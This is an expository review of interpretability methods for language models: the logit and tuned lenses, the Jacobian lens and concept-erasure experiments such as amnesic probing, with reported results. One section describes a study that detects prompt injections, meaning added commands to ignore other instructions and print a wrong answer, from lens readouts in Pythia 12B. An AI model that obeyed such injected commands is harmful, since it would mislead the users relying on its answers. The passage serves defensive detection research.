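Belrose and colleagues argue that a bias this large rules out reading the lens's output as a belief that changes with new evidence. A rational agent's beliefs should not change in a direction that an observer can predict. But anyone who knew which words the logit lens underrates could predict at an early layer that the probabilities of those words would tend to rise by the final layer. This objection applies to the lens, and the model's final probabilities may still be sensible.

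### Building the tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects two assumptions behind the logit lens. One is that the remaining layers' updates can be treated as zero. Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the last layer adds 2 to the preference for "are" over "is" in every sentence. The earlier layers can compensate by outputting −1 after a plural subject and −3 after a singular one, which gives correct final preferences of +1 and −1. The logit lens, applied before the last layer, would predict "is" both times. Adding 2 fixes the problem, so Belrose and colleagues give each layer a learned offset $b_l$.

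The logit lens also assumes that every layer represents features in the directions that the unembedding reads. Belrose and colleagues checked this by comparing the covariance matrices of hidden states, which record how the entries vary together. In Pythia 12B, two entries with enormous variance appear at layer 4 and dominate all later comparisons. With those two removed, the matrices still become steadily less alike the farther apart the layers are, a pattern called representational drift. In many models, the last layer also changes the covariance sharply, so a lens that treats earlier hidden states as final ones may misread them.

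To correct for drift, the tuned lens multiplies each hidden state by a learned matrix $A_l$ before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l\big(h^{(l)}\big) = \mathrm{LogitLens}\big(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

Together, $A_l$ and $b_l$ are called the translator for layer $l$. Training chooses them to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final output $p$ to the lens's output $q_l$:

$$\min_{A_l,\,b_l}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_l)\big]$$

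The model stays frozen during training. The translator starts as the identity, so at first it is exactly the logit lens. It then trains for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of translators for one model takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. Training a new unembedding for each layer instead would require about 100 million parameters per layer for a model the size of pythia-1b, compared with 4 million for a translator. Belrose and colleagues found that this alternative also needed more data and often gave worse predictions.

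The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and lower prediction error in every model family tested, with models of up to 20 billion parameters. A translator trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a small loss. The loss was larger when the layers' covariances were less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). This supports drift as an explanation for the logit lens's failures.

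### Why the target is the model's own output

The tuned lens trains its translator to match the model's own output, not to predict the word that really comes next in the text. A hidden state may contain useful information that the model doesn't use. A translator trained on the real next word would learn to use that information, and might then predict better than the model does. When the target is the model's output, predicting better than the model doesn't improve the translator's training score. Belrose and colleagues chose this target to avoid the problem that control tasks were meant to detect, in which a probe learns the task by itself.

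Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, compared the two targets using sequences for which the true probability of each next letter can be calculated exactly. They gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, sequences of 20,000 letters generated by random processes with hidden states. For most models and processes, translators trained on the true probabilities came closer to them than the model's own output did. The models' hidden states therefore contained predictive information that did not fully reach the output. Balcells and colleagues caution that this kind of lens may reveal mechanisms the model doesn't use.

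They also trained standard tuned lenses, with the model's output as the target. At early and middle layers, these too came closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output did. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the model has a nearly optimal prediction midway and that its later layers make it slightly worse, perhaps because of patterns learned from ordinary text. Alternatively, the model's output may be the right answer plus some noise. A simple map fitted to thousands of outputs would average some of that noise away, so the lens could be more accurate than the outputs it was fitted to even if the model never made the better prediction. Training a lens to match the model's output doesn't reward it for adding information, but it doesn't guarantee that the model has already made the prediction that the lens decodes.

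### Do the lens and the model rely on the same directions?

A lens could match the model's output by using features that merely correlate with it. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then removes them from the model. They define the influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ as the average change in the function's output when $v$ is erased:

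$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

The erasure $r(h, v)$ sets the component of $h$ along $v$ to its average over the dataset. Setting it to zero could be misleading, because some components are always large and barely vary. These carry almost no information about the input, but zeroing them would still severely disrupt the model's output.

Like amnesic probing, the method looks for directions whose removal does damage. It first finds the direction with the most influence on the lens, then repeatedly finds the most influential direction at right angles to all those already found. Belrose and colleagues erased each direction from the model's hidden states and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, influence on the lens and influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence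 on the lens but little on the model, which is good evidence that the lens was not relying on spurious features.

However, the model was more sensitive than the lens. Erasing even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. One reason may be that the lens decodes each position separately, whereas the researchers erased each direction at every position. This also changes what later attention heads can carry from one token to another. A hidden state must supply information for predicting later words too, but the lens is trained to predict only the next one.

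Influence measures how much an output changes but not how it changes. If erasing a direction made the lens favour "dog" and the model favour "cat", the direction could still score highly on both. Stimulus–response alignment tests whether the two outputs move the same way. Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a random other text. For each token $t$, let $s_t$ be the resulting change in the lens's log-probability and $r_t$ the change in the model's, after subtracting the weighted average change from each. The alignment is

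$$\frac{\sum_t w_t\, s_t r_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t s_t^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t w_t r_t^2}}$$

where the weight $w_t$ is the model's original probability for the token, so rare tokens count for little. The score is 1 if both outputs shift in exactly the same proportions and −1 if they shift in opposite ones. In Pythia 160M, alignment rose towards the later layers, and at every layer it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

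A lens could pass both tests while decoding a prediction that the model has not made yet. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a middle layer might mark the subject as plural, while only a much later layer turns "plural" into a preference for "are". A translator can learn to map the plural direction straight to "are", because the two nearly always go together in the final output. Erasing the direction would then lower the probability of "are" in both the lens and the model, so its influence would be high in both and their outputs would move the same way. But the lens would show "are" at the middle layer, where the model has only marked the subject as plural. The tests therefore establish that the lens uses information that the model also uses, but not when the model turns that information into a word.

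Belrose and colleagues have separate evidence that layers refine a prediction step by step. In Pythia 6.9B, they compared each layer's update with the direction in which a small change would lower the prediction error fastest. In every layer, the update pointed at least slightly in that direction at least 95% of the time. Deleting any single layer except the first hardly affected the error, which fits a series of small corrections. But the cosine between the update and the best direction was never larger than 0.05, so at most about 0.25% of an update's squared length lay along that direction. That is far more than chance would produce in so many dimensions, but the layers could still be doing much computation that doesn't immediately improve the next-token prediction.

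### Prompt injections, hard questions and fine-tuned models

A lens can be useful even if its readings are not the model's actual intermediate predictions. Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions from nine datasets, with and without an added command to ignore all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. They recorded the lens's log-probability for each possible answer at every layer, then trained a standard outlier detector on the records from normal prompts only.

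The table gives each method's AUROC for telling injected prompts from normal ones. The baseline measures the distance between a prompt's middle-layer hidden state and those of normal prompts, without using a lens.

| Dataset | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Model's accuracy, normal → injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
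| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 54.3% → 0.0% |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 60.7% → 6.5% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly so on five of the nine datasets, but the baseline did equally well on all five. The tuned lens clearly outperformed the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, and it did worse on two datasets. The test was also easy, because only the wrong answer varied in the injected line. So the results show that an injection detectably changes the series of predictions, but they give little reason to prefer a lens to a plain comparison of hidden states.

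Halawi and colleagues had used the logit lens to find that when a prompt contains wrongly answered examples, predictions decoded from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final ones. The tuned lens allowed Belrose and colleagues to extend this test to BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In three of these models, accuracy on one task peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. Later layers seem to learn from the bad examples and override a better answer.

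They measured prediction depth, the number of layers after which the tuned lens's top answer stops changing, for questions of differing difficulty. Using 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B, they compared it with when in training the model's answer to the same question stopped changing. On all 11 datasets with reported results, questions that the model settled later in training also tended to need more layers. The tuned lens's rank correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 and were higher than the logit lens's on eight datasets. On QQP, the correlation was −0.34 with the logit lens and 0.59 with the tuned lens, so the choice of lens can reverse a conclusion.

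Tuned lenses also transfer well to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues trained one on LLaMA 13B and used it on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA. On general text, the transferred lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than a lens trained on Vicuna. On a dataset of conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly. Fine-tuning seems to leave the relevant representations largely in place, at least for this pair.

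Their attempt to change a model using the tuned lens had more limited success. They decoded the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream, then switched off the 20 neurons whose vectors most promoted toxic words. In OPT-125M, this reduced the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 39%, compared with 43% when they chose the neurons using the logit lens. The procedure had no significant effect in the four other models they tried.

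### Uses and tests in 2026

Both lenses are still in use. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies them to protein language models, whose tokens are amino acids, to follow how the prediction changes with depth. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the logit lens to find when a model settles on an answer while it is still writing out its reasoning. They count the model as committed once the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They then compare this signal with whether the answer has already appeared in the text. The two agreed on only 61.9% of reasoning steps across nine models and seven benchmarks. In most mismatches, the signal had already stabilised and the model kept writing.

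Tuned lenses and the logit lens gave the same yes-or-no result on at least 99.2% of steps in four further checks, so the choice of lens made little difference here. But both lenses could be wrong in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that a probability of 0.3 amounts to a commitment. A better test replaced the text of the apparently idle steps with other text. This changed the accuracy of the final answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that the model did not need those steps.

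The output of a lens can also contain much more than a prediction. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of simple objects and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a cylinder in the image?" They then trained linear probes on the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, these probes identified which of eight colours the object was 62% of the time, even though the question often didn't mention a colour. Probes on the full hidden state reached 85%, and probes on only the final "yes" and "no" scores reached 14%, barely above chance.

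So the exact scores at each layer vary with image features that are irrelevant to the answer. The lens itself has little to do with this, because probes on an equal number of the model's highest final scores, taken over many tokens, predicted colour at least as well. Two hidden states can give the same top prediction and still differ in many other ways.

Other experiments test whether a better decoder is a better guide to the model's computation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states to make a given answer more likely. In Gemma-2-2B, the layer chosen with the logit lens was the best or nearly the best for four of five kinds of task. The layer chosen with the tuned lens was that good only for geography. Steering at the tuned lens's layer had 8% of the best possible effect for analogies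 and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic.

Yet the tuned lens was often the better decoder. At layer 22, it scored 0.698 on the geography task, compared with 0.260 for the logit lens. The reversal probably occurs because a steering direction has to reach the output through the model's own unembedding, without a translator. The tuned lens can decode information that the model cannot yet express as a word, which is a disadvantage when the aim is to find where the model can express it.

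This fits the criticism by Barez and colleagues that the tuned lens is designed to find what the model is likely to predict rather than what it is computing. They cite evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. In a two-step question, for example, a translator has every incentive to go straight to the final answer and ignore the intermediate one. (The Jacobian lens avoids training on the final output, and instead averages how small changes to a hidden state affect later outputs.)

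The tuned lens did worst on images. Many models that accept pictures turn each patch of an image into a vector and feed these "visual tokens" to a language model along with the text. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, decoded such tokens at several layers and asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words described the patch or its surroundings. GPT-5's verdicts matched those of human annotators 84.4% of the time. LatentLens, their own method, doesn't use the unembedding at all. It compares the hidden state with a library of hidden states from about three million image captions and returns the closest matches. These are the shares of visual tokens with at least one fitting word, averaged over layers:

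| Method | OLMo with CLIP encoder | Qwen2 with SigLIP encoder | LLaMA3 with DINOv2 encoder | LLaMA3 with SigLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 34.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Tuned lens | 25.2% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 8.9% |
| LatentLens | 72.3% | 74.3% | 77.4% | 62.3% |

The translators began as the identity, so any score below the logit lens's means that training them made the decoded words less fitting. In OLMo, training raised the score at early layers but lowered it by 31 to 44 percentage points at layers 24 to 31. Too little data may partly explain the drop, since Krojer and colleagues trained on about 1.15 million visual tokens, compared with 66 million text tokens in the original recipe. But the translator is also trained to match the model's output at an image patch, which is a poor target. These models learned only to predict the words of a caption, so their output at an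 image patch was never trained to mean anything.

Even a perfect match would give the next word rather than the content of the patch. For one patch that showed the printed word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "potato". LatentLens found readable content in most of the visual tokens, so the low scores of both older lenses do not mean that the tokens lack it. Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether the model uses that content when it writes a caption.

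## Reading what an activation disposes the model to say, with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies each hidden state by a matrix of the same shape as the tuned lens's. This matrix is computed from derivatives, which measure how small changes to a hidden state would affect what the model writes, immediately or later in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the lens to look for concepts that Anthropic's Claude models are disposed to put into words, including ones they never write. "Global workspace" refers to a neuroscientific theory of conscious access, but the evidence about how the models compute doesn't depend on that comparison.

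### Averaging over a thousand prompts

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for a function with several inputs and outputs. For example, the function that turns $(x, y)$ into $(xy,\; x+y)$ has the Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the first output by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. If $y$ is 10 instead, the same change raises the first output by 0.10. A Jacobian therefore describes a function only near one point.

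In the J-lens, the input is the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$, and the output is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The lens averages the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts similar to the model's training text, and over all such pairs of positions:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(l)}_{t}}\right]$$

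This gives one square matrix per layer. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by that matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JLens}\big(h^{(l)}\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}\big(J_l h^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity, this is the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts is meant to separate what a concept generally disposes the model to say from what the model does with it in one context. Suppose a hidden state represents "spider". Strengthening that representation makes "eight" more likely if the prompt asks how many legs the animal has, and "flies" more likely if it asks what the animal eats. A Jacobian from either prompt alone would mix that particular use with the model's general tendency to say "spider". Over a thousand varied prompts, the particular uses should mostly average out, leaving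 the general tendency.

Later positions matter because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. At the token "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", a model already retrieves "basketball", although that is unlikely to be the next word. Nanda notes that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that use a single output position are only slightly better than the logit lens.

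### A small part of the hidden state

Each row of $W_U J_l$ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in the space of hidden states. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this is the steepest direction for steering the model towards that token, to first order and on average across contexts. A hidden state's projection onto the vector determines the token's rank in the readout, so the vector can serve as a linear probe that needs no labelled examples.

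The vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions, so the vectors together could probably produce any hidden state at all. To pick out something more specific, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points that a few vectors can produce with no negative weights:

$$\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually at most 25. At a typical position in the middle layers, vectors beyond about the 25th improve the fit no more than random directions do. The J-space resembles the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, except that the model's vocabulary fixes the directions in advance.

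The nearest point in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in hidden states, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens's readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. They become meaningful about 38% of the way through, and in the last few layers they mainly show the next token.

### Derivatives and regressions

The tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer, and a toy case shows how the J-lens can avoid this. Suppose a hidden state contains a number $A$ that is always 0 or 2, and a later layer writes $B = 1$ whenever $A$ is greater than 1. Let $A$ stand for "spider" and $B$ for "eight". At the earlier layer, a good lens should show only "spider", because the model has not yet computed "eight".

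A regression of $B$ on $A$ has a slope of

$$\frac{1 - 0}{2 - 0} = 0.5$$

and predicts $B$ perfectly, so a lens based on it would show "eight" too early. The derivative of $B$ is 0 both at $A = 0$ and at $A = 2$, because a tiny change to $A$ never takes it past 1. A lens based on derivatives would not show "eight" until the model had written it.

The tuned lens can rely on the same correlation, although Belrose and colleagues did not fit it by least squares. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found even the logit lens more useful than the tuned lens for inspecting a model's internal computation.

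However, a derivative of 0 is misleading here, because $A$ completely determines $B$. Changing $A$ from 2 to 0 changes $B$ from 1 to 0, but neither derivative shows this. The lens could also miss $A$ itself. If the model said "spider" only when $A$ was greater than 1, small changes to $A$ would not affect that word's score, and the lens would show nothing even at $A = 2$. Finding this kind of dependence requires a larger intervention, such as replacing one concept with another.

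The difference between the two methods also depends on how the hidden states are distributed. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, use a theorem by the statistician Charles Stein to show that if hidden states $h$ follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of a smooth function $f$ is exactly the slope of the best linear regression:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_f(h)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(h), h\big)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

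Suppose that in the toy case $A$ has a Gaussian distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, and a very steep ramp replaces the step in $B$. The derivative is enormous for the few values of $A$ near 1 and zero elsewhere. Its average and the regression slope are both about 0.40, so the J-lens would show "eight" as early as a regression would. The only reason this didn't happen in the original case is that $A$ was never near the threshold.

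Yan and colleagues measured the gap between the average Jacobian and the best regression in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Both this gap and the error that no linear map can avoid were larger in earlier layers, which they use to explain why early readouts are poor. But they judge the lens by how well it predicts the final hidden state, which is the wrong target for finding out what a layer contains now. Some of what they call bias may stop the J-lens from showing what later layers will compute instead.

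They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total strength of the Jacobians. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs made intermediate concepts easier to read on average. Across six tasks, the number of layer-and-position cells with an expected concept among the top ten tokens rose from 18.7 to 22.1, though it fell slightly on multi-step questions. Using only each position's effect on its own output gave a count of 17.1, so later positions seem to matter less in this model than Nanda's account of the Claude results suggests.

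### Changing the unspoken step

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from the description to "spider" and from "spider" to "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens shows it in Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" by changing each hidden state $h$ to

$$\tilde h = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

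The columns of $V$ are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the hidden state's two coordinates along them, and $\sigma$ swaps those coordinates. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

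Swapping the intermediate vector, such as "spider", took effect earlier than swapping the answers' own vectors, such as "8", by a median of about 17%. If the intermediate swap changed the answer only because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The difference is good evidence that the model represents the spider before it works out the number of legs.

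A second experiment tested whether the J-space is special or whether any representation of the concept would work as well. For each intermediate concept, the researchers averaged hidden states over various prompts that implied it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. They split the resulting direction into its J-space part, which typically held only 10–15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping each part in 90 two-step prompts gave these results:

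| What they swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged direction | 61% |
| The rest of the averaged direction | 28% |
| The rest, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part therefore has most of the causal effect. The other part also has some effect, but most of it disappears when the concept cannot re-enter the J-space in later layers.

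If many parts of the model read the same representation, one swap should also work for many kinds of question. Exchanging "France" for "China" correctly changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap. Swaps of number words failed especially often, perhaps because the model represents small numbers along directions other than those of their tokens.

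In one longer calculation, the intermediate results appeared in the order needed to compute the answer. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the J-lens ranking about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching in activations from other inputs showed that the same depths mattered for the answer. Nanda cautions that the stages may be less distinct than they look, because the ranking covers only 25 evenly spaced layers. But he finds the ordering particularly convincing, partly because directions obtained without the J-lens gave the same result.

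### Removing the J-space

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also suppressed the contents of the J-space. At each position, over a range of layers, they removed the hidden state's projection onto each of the ten most strongly active J-lens vectors. They exempted any token among the model's ten most likely outputs, to avoid blocking the answer itself. In Sonnet 4.5, the strongest version of this suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

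They then tested the model on fourteen tasks. Scores hardly changed for multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), judgements of sentiment and grammaticality, and questions whose answers could be copied from a passage. On tasks including translation, summaries, analogies, trivia and sonnets, Sonnet 4.5 scored well below the smaller Haiku 4.5, whose J-space was left intact. Scores on mathematical word problems fell less when the model could write out its reasoning, which fits the idea that it otherwise keeps intermediate results in the J-space.

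The researchers conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and shallow processing does not. But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. Most of the tasks the model could still do without the J-space involve choosing a label or copying a phrase, while those it failed require it to produce its own words. Trivia questions and MMLU both draw heavily on factual knowledge, yet the model could still do only MMLU. J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect which words the model produces, so removing them could damage longer answers even if the reasoning were intact.

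A more targeted test avoids this problem. The model read eight passages whose language was obvious but never named, and the researchers replaced, for example, "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so even a word prominent in the readout may have no effect on what the model is doing.

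Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the line at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear in the lens, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The pattern held across eleven passages.

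### Attempts on other models

Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have to repeat these experiments on other models. Nanda worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and made a J-lens from only 25 short prompts. Anthropic's tests had found that ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand. Nanda considers the core claims replicated. For example, the lens showed the correct spelling of a misspelled word, and swapping English concepts changed the model's answers in other languages. The experiments on arithmetic and on planning rhymes failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker than Claude.

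The results on two-step questions were weaker evidence of an intermediate step than they first looked, because swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. This fits a simpler explanation of the original experiment. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the model might never identify France as a separate step. It could combine a general "Frenchness" from "champagne" with "capital city" to get "Paris" directly. Swapping "France" for another country would still change the answer, because "France" and "Paris" share that Frenchness.

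Nanda rejects this explanation for Claude because the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap. He suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy. That is plausible, but the strongest evidence for a separate intermediate step still comes from models that outsiders cannot examine.

Other open models do respond to swaps of intermediate concepts. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) studied concepts of several tokens, such as "black hole", for which the J-lens can show only "black". They used the lens to suggest first words, had the model complete them, and derived a direction for each complete phrase from the model's hidden states. In 2,400 trials per model, they counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the top ten predictions and the old one dropped out. With the J-lens version, this happened in 15.7% of trials for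 Qwen3.6-27B, 38–44% for three smaller models and 59.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. With random directions, it happened in at most 1.6%. The effect is clearly not limited to Claude, although entering the top ten is easier than ranking first, and the comparison with random directions cannot rule out the Frenchness explanation.

In a replication on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens ranked the model's eventual next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the small model's lens on 150 passages instead of 30 did not help, and the J-lens was also worse at predicting words further ahead. These results are evidence against the claim that the J-lens is a better decoder in every model. They are weaker evidence about how well it detects unspoken intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. The logit lens also works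 unusually well on GPT-2. Model size alone may not explain the J-lens's poor results, since *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that it beat the logit lens on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, mainly in the middle layers. On the two hardest sets of prompts, though, neither lens recovered much.

In the newsletter article *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues agree that it does, though less reliably and mostly in later layers. Hoel also reports that open models lack the clear division into early, middle and late layers that the original study describes. Nanda's results partly support this, since Qwen's layers formed four or five overlapping bands instead of three distinct blocks.

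### Misses, false alarms and missing algorithms

If the J-lens readout is empty in the early layers, they may contain no concepts ready to be put into words, or the J-lens may fail to find them. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) shows that the J-lens at least sometimes misses them. The R-lens changes how derivatives pass backwards through the model, for example by treating the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. At "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 20.

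To test whether these earlier readings matter, they removed the direction for the intermediate concept in 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction. The R-lens's advantage in reading concepts grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

Nanda expects the J-lens to produce false positives as well as misses, because averaging over general text gives only a rough direction for each concept. This imprecision should cause more problems for interventions than for readings, because removing a rough direction leaves some of the concept behind, and adding one also adds whatever else it contains. He would therefore use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

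Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms, and says the J-lens finds variables. In the arithmetic example, it shows 21, 42 and 49 in order, but not how the model adds 4 and 17 to get 21. Attribution graphs are one attempt to trace such steps. A possible exception comes from Qwen, where the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" after ambiguous sentences. Steering against those tokens made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, so they may mark the start of a process for identifying the kind of text. Nanda calls this evidence preliminary, since steering can also simply disrupt the model.

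## Removing a concept and measuring what changes

Almost any change to a hidden state makes a model's predictions worse, so damage alone doesn't show that the model was using the information researchers removed. Amnesic probing tries to tie the damage to one property. Researchers find the directions that predict the property, delete them, and compare the change in the model's output with the change from deleting random directions. The deletion step, called concept erasure, has turned out to be the hard part because early methods removed far too much, and newer ones that remove as little as possible can leave the model able to recover the property.

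### Deleting parts of speech from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, studied six properties of words in BERT. To delete a property, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and others had published that year. INLP trains a linear probe with weights $W$ and replaces every hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h$$

where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. Since $Wh' = 0$, the probe now gives every word the same scores. A new probe can usually still find the property along other directions, so INLP trains one, deletes its directions too, and repeats until a probe does no more than a point better than always guessing the commonest label.

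The researchers first removed the concept from BERT's final hidden states, just before the model turns them into words. BERT could see each word it had to output, and before the removal it got about 94% of them right. The table gives all accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy | Guessing the commonest label | Words right, property deleted | Words right, random directions deleted |
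|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Deleting information about the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for deleting random directions. When the researchers masked each word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. The drop also varied by part of speech. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In one set of sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate",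 "say" and "final". These errors are better evidence than the overall drop that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because deleting random directions did not lower accuracy on determiners.

Probes could also predict phrase boundaries well, yet deleting that information did no damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how much a property matters to the model, and they report a rank correlation close to zero between accuracy and damage (p = 0.87). That correlation is weak evidence, partly because raw accuracy is a poor way to compare properties. The named-entity probe's 93.5%, for example, is only 7 points better than guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from each probe's accuracy in the same table gives a rank correlation with damage of about 0.77, but both correlations are based on only six properties, which is too few to trust either.

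Phrase boundaries are still a good counterexample, at least for the final layer. In the masked version, removing them from the middle layers did lower accuracy, so BERT may have finished using them by the final layer.

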